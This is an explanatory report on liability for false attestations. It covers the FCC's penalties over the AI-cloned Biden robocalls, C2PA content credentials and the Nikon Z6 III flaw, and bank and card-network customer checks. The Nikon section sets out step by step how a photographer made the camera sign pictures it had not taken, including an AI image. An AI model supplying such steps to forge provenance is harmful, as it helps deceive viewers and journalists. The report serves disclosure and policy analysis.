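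### Why the A grade was false

Lingo vouched for the number based on a one-page, check-the-box form that it had drafted itself, dated 2 July 2021. In the form, Life certified that it would identify its own customers and that it had a verified association with the numbers used, including numbers from other carriers. According to the FCC's *Notice of Apparent Liability for Forfeiture* (2024), Lingo gave every call from Life an A-level attestation solely because of that form. Life signed it two and a half years before Kramer picked the treasurer's number, so it could not have checked that number before signing.

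One way a carrier can link a customer to a number under the industry standard is to ascertain, for example "by business agreement", that the customer may use it. Lingo argued that the form was such an agreement. The FCC answered that a blanket form can't shift the whole job of checking onto the customer. Commissioner Brendan Carr voted for the notice but warned against "rulemaking through enforcement", meaning fines for breaking duties that aren't in the existing rules.

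The FCC's reading is better, because a carrier that relies on a customer's promise about every number the customer might use has not ascertained anything about a particular number. Carr did have a point about the wording, which the FCC was still only proposing to tighten two years later.

Lingo also changed its story. In February 2024 it told the FCC that a switch had "inadvertently" signed Life's calls with an A. In March it said it had verified ownership of the number through its contract with Life. When it settled in August, it admitted that it had done nothing to check the number beyond relying on Life's certification, its past research into Life and Life's 16-year traffic history. The research and traffic history were evidence of who Life was, which would have supported a B, but not of who held the number.

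The same form covered all of Life's calls, and Lingo hadn't checked any of the numbers Life used from other carriers, so its attestations were false even when Life used those numbers honestly. The FCC counted only the calls it had confirmed as spoofed. Shortly before the notice came out, Lingo disclosed that it had given an A to 13,235 calls from Life showing the treasurer's number. That is more than the 9,581 calls Life had reported in total, though the two companies may have been counting different things. The FCC had no time to check the new figure and left it out of the fine.

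### What each party paid

On 6 February 2024 the FCC ordered Lingo to stop originating illegal robocalls and told other carriers that they could block Lingo's traffic if it didn't act within 48 hours. In May the FCC proposed a $2 million fine, an action it called first-of-its-kind (FCC, 2024). It based the fine on $1,000 for each of 2,000 calls that staff had verified. The legal maximum was $24,496 per violation, or about $49 million for the same calls.

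Lingo settled in August for $1 million, payable to the US Treasury. Under the consent decree attached to the FCC's *Order* (2024), it owed $100,000 within 30 days and three more payments of $300,000, the last due in August 2025. There is no public confirmation that Lingo made the payments, and no sign that it defaulted.

The decree also allows Lingo to give an A only when it provided the number to the caller. Lingo can apply this rule from its own records, but honest callers who got their numbers elsewhere can get no better than a B. Lingo must also collect documents from customers who buy the kind of line Life used, which lets them show numbers from other carriers, and it may not take payment in cryptocurrency, gift cards or cash. These duties end in August 2027, but the FCC may extend them if Lingo breaks them.

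The FCC fined Kramer $6 million in September 2024. It verified 3,000 of the calls, set a base fine of $1,000 for each, and doubled the total because he had acted deliberately and caused substantial harm. He never contested the proposed fine and has refused to pay it.

The FCC can't collect an unpaid fine itself, but it can refer the fine to the Justice Department, which would then have to sue. In June 2026, the Supreme Court upheld the FCC's way of imposing fines in a dispute over penalties against AT&T and Verizon (Birle, *Supreme Court upholds FCC's ability to penalize AT&T and Verizon*, 2026). According to Talk 650 KSTE's *SCOTUS Sides With FCC Over Carrier Fines* (2026), a company gets a jury trial only if the Justice Department sues to enforce the fine. The ruling makes the penalty against Kramer harder to attack, but there is no sign that the department has sued him.

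New Hampshire also prosecuted Kramer. He initially faced more than two dozen charges (Ramer and Swenson, 2024, *Political consultant behind fake Biden robocalls faces $6 million fine*), but by the trial there were 22, 11 for voter suppression and 11 for impersonating a candidate. Kramer admitted arranging the calls and testified that he had meant them as a warning about AI. His lawyers argued that the voter-suppression law didn't apply because the primary was a straw poll that the national party had not sanctioned. They also argued that the message never named Biden, who was not a declared candidate. A jury acquitted Kramer on every count on 13 June 2025 (Ramer, 2025, *New Hampshire jury acquits consultant behind AI robocalls mimicking Biden*).

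The League of Women Voters and three voters sued Kramer, Lingo, Life and Voice Broadcasting under the Voting Rights Act, the federal robocall statute and New Hampshire election law. Kramer never responded. A magistrate judge explained in the U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Report and Recommendation* (2025) that his acquittal didn't protect him, because the civil claims involved different statutes and a lower burden of proof. She recommended $2,500 for each voter, tripled to $7,500 because Kramer had acted knowingly. All three voters had recognised the call as fake and voted anyway.

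The district judge accepted the recommendation in November 2025 and barred Kramer from running similar schemes. According to Insurance Journal (2025), Kramer said he would not pay the $22,500 or the FCC's $6 million.

The plaintiffs settled with the companies. Lingo had argued that its deal with the FCC weakened the case for an injunction, but the plaintiffs disputed this in the League of Women Voters' *Plaintiffs' Response to Notice of Settlement* (2024). They dropped their claims against Lingo in March 2025, after settling with it. Free Speech For People, which represented them, lists that settlement and one other on its case page, *League of Women Voters of New Hampshire v. Kramer*.

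The other settlement, with Life and Voice Broadcasting, became a court order in May 2025. The U.S. District Court for the District of New Hampshire's *Consent Judgment* (2025) contains no damages, and each side bore its own costs. The two companies must now:

- obtain a signed attestation for each caller ID and keep it in a database;
- check automatically that the client who signed is the client using the number;
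- have an employee listen to each recorded message before any calls go out;
- drop a client, without a refund, who spoofs numbers or tries to intimidate voters, and alert the authorities.

The order has no end date, and a breach would be contempt of court.

### The voice company and the carrier

Eleven Labs was not a defendant in the civil suit, and neither of the FCC's two penalties was against it. Lingo had to agree to a $1 million penalty and three years of supervision. Yet a company that runs a voice tool is ordinarily better placed to notice a problem than a carrier like Lingo, because it handles the words and the voice rather than a phone number and a stream of calls.

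The difference comes from what the law covers. The FCC's attestation rules apply to carriers, and Lingo had made a formal statement that investigators could compare with the facts. The Truth in Caller ID Act covers people who cause false caller ID to be sent, and the federal robocall statute covers those who initiate calls themselves or through agents. The FCC confirmed in February 2024 that the robocall statute's limits on artificial voices cover AI-generated ones, but that ruling restricts callers, not the companies whose software makes the voice. Nobody has tested in this case whether a voice company could be liable under some other law.

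Geoffrey Starks, another commissioner, wrote that the calls might have had less impact if Kramer had not been able to copy Biden's voice so easily, or if Lingo had not "rubber stamped" so many of them. The FCC's penalties addressed only the second of these failures. The FCC also didn't penalize Voice Broadcasting or Life, although Voice Broadcasting had the recording, the number and the client's name. Lingo was liable for what it had asserted, and companies with more information paid nothing to the FCC because they had made no statement covered by its attestation rules.

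### Which checks would have stopped the calls

Checking identities would not have been enough. Kramer was a known consultant who dealt with Voice Broadcasting under his own name, and Lingo had already researched Life. The FCC wrote in its notice that Lingo "would have likely discovered the hoax" if it had known its customer properly, but elsewhere in the notice it said only that reasonable checks could potentially have limited the consequences. The second claim is easier to believe, because knowing Life better would not have told Lingo what Kramer had recorded.

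An honest grade from Lingo might not have stopped the calls. The FCC believes that the A grade made other carriers less likely to block or flag them. A B grade would have removed this false reason to trust the calls, but there is no estimate of how many it would have stopped. Lingo could have blocked its own share by refusing any call from a number it had not assigned, though this would also have blocked calls from many lawful businesses. Life appears to have used other carriers too. By the original counts, 5,603 of the calls did not go through Lingo.

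Voice Broadcasting could have stopped all of the calls by sending a code to the treasurer's number or just calling it, because Kramer could not have passed that check. He might then have used a number of his own with the same fake voice, but the calls would have been less convincing and easier to trace. He had told the magician that nobody could trace the calls because they were spoofed.

Playing the recording would have been a better check because it would have worked whatever number the consultant used. The company would have heard the president seeming to tell his own supporters not to vote, in a message ordered by a private consultant. Somebody at the company had to handle the audio to add the opt-out sentence, though the FCC didn't specify in its account whether anyone listened to the rest. The check would also have taken little time, because all 9,581 calls carried the same short recording.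 A company whose customers each produce different material can't check it as easily.

The most valuable part of the 2025 settlement's plan requires Life and Voice Broadcasting to do this listening. The signed attestations are weaker. Kramer could have signed one for the treasurer's number, and the automated check would then have confirmed only that the caller was the client who signed. Relying on such attestations is close to the mistake Lingo made with Life, though a promise about one named number at least leaves evidence against the person who made it.

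Eleven Labs could have stopped this recording if its tool had refused to copy the president's voice without permission. Searching the script for Biden's name would have failed because the script doesn't include it. The company would have needed to recognise the voice, which is feasible for a sitting president but much harder for a private person. Kramer would still have had a day and a half to find another tool or a human impressionist, so a refusal might only have delayed him.

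The companies' records did help after the calls. On 7 February, 17 days later, Life identified Kramer as the client in response to an FCC subpoena. The magician did not speak publicly until 23 February, and Kramer admitted his part three days after that.

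## Content credentials and the Nikon certificate failure

The fake Biden recording reached voters with a grade for the phone number but no record of where the voice came from. Content credentials are meant to store that record inside picture, video and sound files. Six companies, including Microsoft, Adobe and the BBC, started work on the standard in 2021, according to The Washington Post's *We uploaded a fake video to 8 social apps* (2025). Their coalition, C2PA, had more than 300 members by September 2025. In early 2026, C2PA published version 2.3, which extended the standard to live video and plain text.

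A credential can be false, as when a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken, or it can disappear before the file reaches the viewer. The second failure seems to be far more common.

### How a file gets its credential

Suppose the owner of Harrow Lamps gives up on AI pictures and photographs her lamp with a camera that supports the standard.

1. The camera's software writes a few statements about the picture, such as that the camera has just created it and which model of camera it is. C2PA calls these assertions.
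2. The software adds a hash of the picture as another assertion.
3. It lists the assertions in a single record, the claim, and signs the claim with a private key.
4. If the camera has a connection, it can send a hash to a time-stamp authority, which works like a notary and returns a signed note of the time. It can also ask the certification authority whether the certificate is still good, and keep the answer.
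5. The software packs all of this into a manifest and embeds it in the picture file. "Content credential" is the everyday name for a manifest.
6. If she crops the picture, the editing program can add a second manifest that refers to the first, so the history builds up.
7. A viewer's software checks the hash, the signature and the certificate.

A photographer who works offline can add the time-stamp later, as long as the certificate hasn't expired. Without a time-stamp, the credential stops being valid when the certificate expires.

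A credential can pass every test and still contain very little. C2PA (2025) lists 20 standard assertions but requires only two, the hash and a list of actions such as "created" or "edited". The technical specification, C2PA's *Content Credentials*, also separates statements that the signer makes from statements that its software merely gathered, which might include a caption that came with the file. The signer vouches only for its own statements, but few viewers will know to look for the difference. The open-source toolkit for reading and writing credentials treats a statement as gathered unless the developer has marked its type as the signer's own, according to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Settings reference*. (The initiative promotes the standard and maintains the toolkit.)

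Checking software can report that a manifest is well-formed, valid or trusted. "Well-formed" means it has the right structure, and "valid" means nobody has tampered with it. "Trusted" means only that the signer's certificate leads back to the trust list, although the word suggests that somebody has confirmed the picture.

### Who gets on the trust list

C2PA keeps its own trust list, separate from the one web browsers use. For the first few years it maintained an interim list internally. In 2025 it opened a conformance programme, which now decides who gets on the official list. Certification authorities and makers of products that create or check credentials can join. Each signs a legal agreement and supplies evidence that it meets the rules, and C2PA publishes the names of those it accepts. According to C2PA's FAQ, a camera maker or AI company must have its product accepted before a listed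 authority will issue it a signing certificate.

Trust Over IP's *The C2PA Conformance Program* (2025), a summary of a talk by Scott Perry, explains that participants would at first assert their own compliance, because audits were complex and the coalition wanted to launch quickly. This resembles the form Lingo relied on, although a camera maker at least knows its own camera. C2PA describes a stronger process, in which an administering authority vets each product and the maker may have to supply live evidence from the device's hardware when it requests a certificate.

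Each certificate also records a security level, of which there were two at launch. The level is this system's closest equivalent to a phone carrier's A, B or C. It indicates how well the product protects its key and records, regardless of who uses the product or what the picture shows.

The move to the official list is incomplete. C2PA froze the interim list on 1 January 2026, but certificates already on it still work until they expire, and anything signed with them stays valid under the old rules. According to the Content Authenticity Initiative's *Trust lists*, the public Verify website, where anyone can check a file, still uses the interim list. Verify could therefore show a new product that went through the conformance programme as an unknown signer, while an older product that never went through it passes.

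### What an AI company's signature tells a viewer

When The Washington Post made a video with Sora, OpenAI's video tool, in October 2025, the file's credential included the phrases "Created using Generative AI" and "Issued by OpenAI". A viewer who checks this credential learns that something holding OpenAI's key signed the file, that nobody has altered it since, and that OpenAI states a generative model made it. If the credential has a time-stamp, the viewer also learns that the file existed by that time.

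The viewer doesn't learn who asked for the video. The standard has a place for the prompt, but the signer can leave it empty. The credential also can't show whether the event happened, whether the people in the video agreed to appear or whether posting it is lawful. "Issued by OpenAI" could be read to mean that OpenAI published the clip. OpenAI issued the record, and it may know nothing about how the customer will use the video.

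The name in the credential belongs to whoever holds the signing key. If Harrow Lamps uses an app that reaches a model through an API, the signer could be any of several companies, or none of them.

| How the lamp picture is made | Who signs | Name a viewer can find |
|---|---|---|
| In the AI company's own app | The AI company | The AI company |
| In another company's app, and the API provider signs what its model produces | The API provider | The API provider, but not the app |
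| In the same app, but only the app builder signs | The app builder | The app builder, and perhaps the model if the builder mentions it |
| In an app that edits the picture and keeps the provider's record as part of the history | Both | The app builder first, then the API provider |
| In an app where neither company signs, or where saving the file drops the record | Nobody | None |

The shop's name appears in none of these rows unless somebody adds an identity extension, and a reseller between the app and the API provider doesn't appear either. The last row was the default for developers using Sora. The Post reported that the developer version added neither the credential nor the visible watermark. The same model could therefore produce a marked video in OpenAI's own app and an unmarked one in somebody else's.

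OpenAI stated that all Sora videos carry the metadata, but two tests found that downloads from its own app did not always include it. The Decoder's *ChatGPT fails to spot 92% of fake videos* describes a quick test in which the download button kept the credential, but right-clicking and choosing "Save as" produced a file without it. A LessWrong post, *OpenAI does not appear to be applying watermarks honestly*, reports that only videos downloaded without the visible watermark had credentials. One person ran each test, and OpenAI may have changed the app between them. Still, OpenAI's claim could lead people to assume that a clip with no credential didn't come from Sora.

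An AI company has little reason to put a false "made with AI" record on a file, and a forger has no use for one and will remove it. Someone who wants to discredit a genuine photograph might want such a record, though. They could run the photograph through an AI editor that changes almost nothing, and the editor's record that AI had altered the file would be accurate. Forgers do want a camera's signature on their fakes.

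### How a Nikon camera signed a picture it had not taken

Nikon brought content credentials to one camera, the Z6 III, in a software update released on 27 August 2025. Nikon presented the service as mainly for media organisations and creators who need a high level of trustworthiness. Registered photographers could load a certificate onto the camera through Nikon Imaging Cloud, the company's online service. Nikon called the feature a beta, but the public could use it.

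Within days Adam Horshack, a photographer, had found a way round it. His first method, which PetaPixel's *Nikon Z6 III’s C2PA Functionality Has a Significant Security Vulnerability* describes, used two Z6 IIIs, only one of them with credentials turned on:

1. With the camera that had no credentials, he photographed a graphic that read "Hacked by Horshack!".
2. He moved the memory card to the other camera and turned on multiple exposure, a feature that blends two shots into one.
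3. He chose the picture on the card as the first shot. The camera let him, and Nikon's user manual explains how to do it.
4. He took the second shot with the lens cap on, so it was black and added nothing.
5. The camera blended the two, signed the result and saved it.

The signed picture passed the Content Authenticity Initiative's online checker. Horshack had not tampered with the cryptography, so the key was safe and the signature was real, but the camera had signed a picture whose visible part came entirely from elsewhere.

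His next picture, of a pug flying an airliner, was entirely AI-generated. He converted the data into Nikon's raw file format, grafted it into a file from the camera without credentials, and used multiple exposure as before. According to PetaPixel's *Nikon Can’t Fully Solve the Z6 III’s C2PA Problems Alone*, the camera signed an exact digital copy of the AI image, not a photograph of it.

That distinction matters because any camera can photograph a screen. If somebody displays an AI image on a good monitor and takes a picture of it, the credential correctly records that a camera took a picture, even if the viewer is fooled. Nikon's camera, by contrast, issued a false credential because nobody had taken care to make sure that the signing software checked where the pixels came from. Sony's *Camera Authenticity Solution*, as Sony described it in December 2026, also uses 3D information to test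 whether the subject was a real object or a flat image on a screen. It covers only still pictures.

PetaPixel suggested that the camera could refuse unsigned pictures in multiple exposure mode or stop signing multiple exposures. Both fixes sound easy. The known false pictures are Horshack's demonstrations, and neither PetaPixel nor heise online's *Nikon struggles with security problems in photo authentication* mentions anyone using the trick to deceive the public.

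### What the suspension and revocation achieved

Nikon confirmed the flaw on 4 September and suspended the service. In its notice, which Nikon Rumors reproduced the next day in *Nikon temporarily suspended the Nikon Authenticity Service* (2025), Nikon said only that there was "an issue" and apologised. Later that month Nikon emailed registered customers that it would invalidate every certificate it had issued since the launch. It wrote that the credentials on their pictures were no longer valid and could not serve as proof of provenance. Nikon Rumors published the email in *Nikon sent out a new notice*.

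Nikon's response was quick and severe by the standards of the phone industry. The company acted against its own product within days of the discovery and accepted that authentic pictures would lose their credentials along with the fakes. Horshack himself told PetaPixel that he thought the company had done everything it could.

Suspending the service only stopped new customers from getting certificates. A camera that already had one kept signing until its owner next connected it to Nikon Imaging Cloud, which removed the certificate. Honest owners would eventually connect, but a forger could keep signing images by avoiding the connection.

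The online checkers also kept accepting the pictures. Their software could look up whether an authority had revoked a certificate, but by default it didn't. When Horshack forced the lookup, his fakes failed. He asked the developers of c2patool, an open-source checking program, to turn the lookup on by default.

The live lookup still seems to be off by default. The Content Authenticity Initiative's current settings reference lists it as off, and its *Changelog* for c2patool, which runs to June 2026, records no change to that default. A website that uses the toolkit can change the setting, so the default doesn't prove what every checker does.

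Even with the lookup turned on, if a file already contains an answer about the certificate's status, the toolkit uses that answer and skips the live lookup, unless the developer has turned on a second setting that forces it. A fake signed before the revocation could contain a stored answer, correct at the time, that the certificate was good.

There are sound reasons to leave the lookup off. It needs a connection, slows checking down, and makes it depend on someone else's server. The file being checked also supplies the address to contact, so a hostile file could try to send the software somewhere it shouldn't go. The lookup also reduces privacy, because the certification authority can learn that someone is looking at a picture signed with a particular certificate. But a public website that exists to tell people whether a picture's credentials are good could handle these problems more easily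 than a phone app could.

Nikon Rumors' *Nikon Image Space is no more* (2026) noted on 25 August 2026 that the service was still disabled, a year after the launch. There has been no sign of a restart since.

### Why old signatures survive revocation

The checkers' behaviour was partly deliberate, because C2PA designed credentials to outlive certificates. Content Authenticity Initiative documentation explains that a time-stamp lets software confirm that a signature was made while the certificate was valid, even if the certificate has since expired or been revoked. The software therefore doesn't need to check for revocation online. The specification describes a camera's credential as one that would remain valid indefinitely.

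The rule makes sense when a thief steals a key. Suppose a newspaper photographer signs pictures for three years, and then someone steals the camera. The authority revokes the certificate from the day of the theft. Without time-stamps, nobody could tell the three years of genuine pictures from those the thief signed afterwards. Time-stamps allow the old pictures to pass verification while the thief's fail. A phone carrier doesn't have this problem, because its signature only has to be good while a call connects, whereas a news photograph may need checking decades later.

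The Nikon flaw was there from the first day, so a time-stamp from before the revocation did not prove that a picture was genuine. Suppose a forger had made a signed fake on 1 September and had it time-stamped, and the authority later revoked the certificate with effect from 15 September. Under the rule, the fake would still pass, because the certificate was valid when the camera signed. To catch it, the authority would have to backdate the revocation to 27 August, which would also invalidate every genuine picture signed between then and 15 September. Nikon's email amounted to backdating the revocation. Horshack's fakes failed once he forced the check, as one would expect if they had no trusted time-stamp or if the revocation was backdated far enough. Either way, the default settings hid the result.

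Certificates that last only a few days would shrink the problem, because an offline camera would soon lose the ability to sign and an authority could stop renewing certificates for cameras with the faulty software. They would hurt photographers who spend weeks without a connection, including the war reporters for whom proof of origin is most valuable. For most other users, a certificate that lasts a month or so seems a reasonable compromise.

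The case also shows a limit of the conformance programme, which relies on makers to assert their own compliance. Its security rules cover the signing key and the content before signing, so in principle they apply to a fault like Nikon's. But a maker that hadn't thought about multiple exposure when it built the camera wouldn't have thought about it when asserting compliance. An outside tester would have had a better chance of finding the fault, since Horshack needed only a manual, two cameras and a lens cap.

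### What happens after somebody posts the file

Most people see pictures on social media, where even an accurate credential rarely reaches them. The Washington Post tested this with one Sora video. Its reporters confirmed that the file contained a credential, then posted it to eight large platforms with the default settings. All eight removed the credential. Only YouTube indicated that the clip wasn't real, with a note reading "Altered or synthetic content" in a description that viewers had to open.

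One video isn't enough to estimate a rate, and some platforms had promised less than others. Meta and Pinterest had committed to labelling AI images but not video, and Snapchat appeared to have no connection with C2PA. Still, the companies that own YouTube, Facebook, Instagram and LinkedIn sat on C2PA's steering committee.

Indicator, a publication that investigates deception online, ran a larger test in 2025. Over three weeks it published 516 posts with AI images and videos on Instagram, LinkedIn, Pinterest, TikTok and YouTube. The platforms correctly labelled 169 of them, or 33%. Pinterest did best with 55%. TikTok labelled only videos made with its own AI tool, and Google and Meta often failed to label content made with theirs.

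Indicator repeated the exercise in March 2026 with more than 200 images and videos made with Google, Meta and OpenAI tools (*AI labeling is still very much a work in progress*). LinkedIn and Pinterest labelled 67% of the files they received, YouTube about half and TikTok about a third. Instagram labelled 15 of 105 images, or 14%. Every platform except Instagram had improved. The size of the improvement is uncertain because the two audits used different sets of files.

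These are close to best-case figures. The files came from well-known companies that mark at least some of their output, and Indicator wasn't trying to hide anything. Someone who wants to deceive people can strip the credential first or use a model that never adds one.

Indicator counted labels, while The Post also checked whether the signed record survived. A platform can read the credential when a file arrives, add its own label and discard the credential. Andy Parsons of Adobe told Indicator that many platforms read the data but sometimes use it only internally. When a platform replaces the credential with a label, viewers can no longer check the signature and have to trust the platform. A label may be all that most viewers want, but a journalist who needs to trace the file has lost the evidence.

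Some failures are ordinary technical mismatches. *AI disclosure on social media*, from the International Press Telecommunications Council (IPTC), which sets data standards for news, compares how companies mark their output. Meta's AI tool wrote an older kind of tag, which Instagram recognised on some images but LinkedIn, TikTok and YouTube did not. Pinterest picked up credentials from OpenAI but not from Google, although both used the C2PA format.

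Platforms also alter files for ordinary reasons. They shrink pictures and compress videos, which changes the data, so the hash no longer matches. The standard lets a platform add a new manifest that records the change. As a fallback, the maker of a file can add an invisible watermark or compute a fingerprint (a description of the content that survives small changes), and either can be used to find a stored copy of the manifest. C2PA recommends that a person review any match found by fingerprint, since two similar pictures can have nearly identical fingerprints.

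The tools for keeping credentials exist, but platforms gain little from using them. Platforms may take more interest as the EU, California and others start to require marks on AI output. C2PA says TikTok joined its steering committee in July 2026, but Google, Meta and Microsoft already had seats when The Post ran its test.

### The privacy criticism

*Privacy, Identity and Trust in C2PA* (Kaye and Dixon, 2025), a report for the non-profit research group World Privacy Forum, argues that the standard does much more than label AI content. The metadata can include the precise place where somebody took a picture and details about its maker, and any compatible system can collect this information and pass it on. Somebody who photographs police violence may badly want the picture to be credible but not to lead back to her.

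Kaye and Dixon also point out that a companion specification links credentials to commercial and government identity systems. Some artists want their names on everything they make, but other people don't want to be identified at all. The standard allows sensitive details to be removed and calls for people to opt in, but a company that builds a product on it could override both. C2PA recognises in its own study of possible harms that the system could make people lose control of personal information and help to suppress speech.

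Critics also object that if enough software treats a credential as a good sign, files without one will look suspect, and people who leave it out for safety will seem less honest. This effect is hard to avoid.

A credential is useful only if people give some weight to its presence. Designers can at most stop software from presenting a missing credential as a warning.

C2PA does not appear to have replied directly to the report. In the same month, it published answers to common criticisms without mentioning the World Privacy Forum. Its list of known public reviews has two entries, one from NIST and one from the US National Security Agency and partner agencies. C2PA generally answers criticism by saying that it writes the specification and others decide how to implement it. For example, companies that store manifests may set their own privacy policies. The specification "strongly" encourages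 product makers to let people control what a record includes, but doesn't require it.

That answer is mostly a concession, because Kaye and Dixon's complaint is that companies can ignore the privacy guidance. C2PA could do more through its conformance programme, which they had not reviewed. The programme already requires companies to sign an agreement before they can get a certificate, and C2PA could make a working option for users to leave out their location and name a condition of that agreement.

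### Who is liable for a false credential

A person who forges a picture and uses it to cheat someone is liable for the fraud, though he may never be found. It is much less clear whether anyone who vouched for the picture would have to pay.

C2PA has tried to disclaim responsibility in a notice at the start of its specification, which says that the specification comes "as is", without any warranty, and that anyone who implements or uses it takes on the whole risk. The conformance agreements bind product makers and certification authorities to C2PA, but viewers aren't parties to them. C2PA can decide which products appear on its list, but the programme's published outline includes no compensation for anyone who relied on a false credential.

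A camera maker is more exposed to liability because its signature is its own statement, so in the US it would have trouble using Section 230 as a defense. Under fault-based liability, the injured person would argue that Nikon should have tested a feature that its manual describes. Nikon would answer that the service was in beta and that the company acted within days.

US courts generally limit claims for careless misstatements to the people or groups the speaker meant to guide. A news agency that bought a forged picture could point to Nikon's launch announcement, which named media organisations as the intended users. Someone who saw the picture on Facebook would have a weaker claim, and probably wouldn't have seen the credential. No court seems to have decided such a case.

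An AI company is more likely to face a complaint about a missing credential. If it promises to mark all its output and doesn't, it could face the kind of claim that Yolo did. The person suing would still have to show that the missing mark caused the harm, which is difficult when most platforms would have removed the mark anyway.

No regulator polices camera signatures as the FCC polices call grades, and the Nikon failure led to no known fine or damages. The harm fell on the photographers who had signed up in the first days, because their genuine pictures lost their proof of origin along with the fake picture of a pug.

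## Know-your-customer rules in banking and card payments

If a shop cheats a buyer who paid by card, the card networks' rules decide which company refunds her, whereas someone who trusted one of Nikon's false signatures would have struggled to find a company that owed them money. Since October 2024, UK rules have done much the same for people whom fraudsters trick into sending a bank transfer. Under know-your-customer (KYC) rules, banks and payment companies must also establish who a customer is, and often what the customer does, before and during service. These duties developed separately from the repayment rules, which have better evidence behind them.

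### What a bank must find out

In the US, most of the duties come from the Bank Secrecy Act of 1970 and later amendments to it. The Treasury's Financial Crimes Enforcement Network (FinCEN) writes most of the detailed rules. When Harrow Lamps opens a business account, its bank must do four things:

1. **Identify the customer.** The bank collects the company's name, address and taxpayer number and checks them against documents or databases. For a personal account it also needs a date of birth.
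2. **Find the owners.** The company must name everyone who owns 25% or more of it, plus one person who controls it, and the bank checks those people's identities.
3. **Monitor the account.** The bank learns what the customer expects to do with the account and looks for payments that don't fit, such as a small lamp shop depositing $40,000 in cash every evening.
4. **Report suspicion.** If a transaction of $5,000 or more looks criminal, the bank files a confidential report with FinCEN, usually within 30 days, and must not tell the customer. It separately reports cash transactions above $10,000, suspicious or not.

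The bank also needs a programme to carry out these duties. A rule that FinCEN proposed in April 2026 would require the programme to have four parts, which the law firm Pillsbury lists as internal controls, independent testing, a US-based compliance officer and staff training. The duties to find owners and monitor accounts have sometimes counted as a "fifth pillar", according to the Federal Register's *Anti-Money Laundering and Countering the Financing of Terrorism Programs* (2026). The proposal would put ongoing customer checks among the internal controls.

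Identifying a company's owners is the weakest step. A bank must verify the identity of the people a company names as its owners, but it may take the company's word that they own it unless it has reason for doubt. A fraudster can pay a stranger to pose as the owner, and the stranger's papers will pass because they are real. Lingo made a similar mistake when it took Life's word about phone numbers, although a bank at least checks the named owners' identities.

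In January 2021, Congress required most companies to report their owners to FinCEN so that banks could check what customers told them against an independent record. The Trump administration has since eliminated most of that reporting for US companies but kept the banks' duty to ask customers who owns them (Sanneh, 2026, *Fincen moves to rewrite banks' due diligence requirements*). Banks therefore have less to check the answers against.

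By opening an account, a bank vouches for the holder's identity but not for the holder's honesty. Regulators don't publish the share of accounts that people open with false or borrowed identity documents.

Regulators keep extending the duty to identify customers to new kinds of company. In June 2026 FinCEN (2026) and four other agencies proposed customer identification rules for companies that issue payment stablecoins, digital tokens meant to hold a fixed value.

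### TD Bank's guilty plea

On 10 October 2024 TD Bank, the tenth-largest bank in the US, pleaded guilty to conspiring to launder money, to fail to maintain a proper compliance programme and to fail to file accurate cash reports. Its programme had looked adequate on paper. But according to the Justice Department's announcement, which appears in IRS's *TD Bank pleads guilty to Bank Secrecy Act and money laundering conspiracy* (2024), the bank chose to run no automatic monitoring on 92% of its transaction volume, or about $18.3 trillion, between January 2018 and April 2024. Executives had imposed a "flat cost paradigm", under which budgets could not grow from year to year even though profits and risks did.

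Three money-laundering networks moved more than $670 million through TD Bank between 2019 and 2023. One of them processed more than $470 million, mostly by depositing cash into accounts held in other people's names. Its operators gave bank employees gift cards worth more than $57,000 to keep the deposits going, and the employees left the depositor's name out of required reports. Another network withdrew money from cash machines in Colombia with cards that five TD employees had helped issue.

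Better identity checks at account opening would probably not have stopped this, because the named account holders could have been real people with genuine documents. Counter staff could see that something was wrong, as could anyone who compared the deposits with the supposed business. The bank also let more than $5 billion move through accounts it had already decided to close, much as the phone carriers kept signing calls after losing their certificates.

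The criminal fine and forfeiture came to $1.89 billion. JURIST's *TD Bank pleads guilty to violating anti-money laundering law* (2024) also lists $1.3 billion for FinCEN, $450 million for the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, and $123.5 million for the Federal Reserve. These sums add up to more than the bank paid because agencies credit some payments against each other's penalties. The Justice Department, for example, counted $123.5 million of the forfeiture towards the Federal Reserve's share. Axios' *TD Bank pleads guilty in DOJ money laundering case* (2024) put the total, which went to the government, at more than $3 billion, over four times what the three networks moved.

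### What the checks cost and catch

Nobody has a good answer to what the checks achieve at banks that, unlike TD Bank, do carry them out. The US Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, studied 11 banks and found that complying with the Bank Secrecy Act cost about 2% of operating expenses at each of the three smallest in 2018, and less than 1% at each of the three largest. These shares are modest, but the burden is heaviest for small banks, as it may be for small carriers under the FCC's proposed upstream checks.

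Ronald Pol, a researcher in New Zealand, estimated in 2020 that anti-money-laundering rules worldwide disrupt less than 0.1% of criminal finances, and that compliance costs companies more than a hundred times what the authorities recover. The estimate is rough because nobody knows how much criminal money there is. It also leaves out some of the rules' benefits, since investigators use bank records to convict people without recovering their money, and some criminals avoid banks because they expect questions. Still, disrupting even ten times as much would be a poor result.

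The volume of reporting may be part of the problem. Financial companies filed about 4.6 million suspicious activity reports with FinCEN in the 2023 fiscal year, or more than 12,000 a day. Banks can be penalized for missing a criminal but almost never for filing a pointless report, so cautious staff file many. According to FinCEN's *Fact Sheet* (2026), the April proposal is meant to produce more effective outcomes for banks, police and national-security agencies.

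### How a disputed card payment falls back on the merchant's bank

Card payments are also subject to checks set by private contracts. Visa and Mastercard run the card networks. A shop can take cards only through a merchant's bank, which belongs to a network and holds or sponsors the shop's merchant account. Most shops deal with this bank through a payment processor. Some processors use one master account for thousands of small sellers.

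Suppose someone buys the "brass" lamp from Harrow Lamps by card and finds that it is plastic.

1. She tells the bank that issued her card that the lamp is not what the shop advertised.
2. Her bank disputes the charge through the card network. The industry calls this a chargeback.
3. If the dispute succeeds, the merchant's bank must refund the money.
4. The merchant's bank recovers it from the processor, if the processor holds the merchant account, and the processor recovers it from the shop.
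5. If the shop has vanished, the processor takes the loss. If the processor can't pay either, the merchant's bank does.

The merchant's bank owes the refund however carefully it checked the shop, so this is a form of strict liability, limited to the price of the lamp. Phone carriers have no similar liability. The arrangement also deals with content, the hardest of the four assertions, without anyone examining each sale in advance. The buyer examines the lamp once she has it, and if her complaint is valid, the companies that gave the shop access to the network pay.

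The merchant's bank is exposed, so it has a reason to learn who its merchants are. The card networks also have rules that require it to. The *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Monetary Judgment, and Other Relief* (2026) describes these rules. The Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer-protection law, brought it against the processor Nuvei. Before taking on a merchant, the bank or processor must find out who runs the business and where, what it sells, and how it markets its goods or services. It must check MATCH, Mastercard's list of merchants that other companies have dropped for cause. It must also give the merchant a four-digit code for its line of business, which the networks use to decide how closely to watch the merchant. The code serves some of the same purpose as a call grade, and a processor that picks a harmless-sounding code for a risky merchant has made a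 false attestation.

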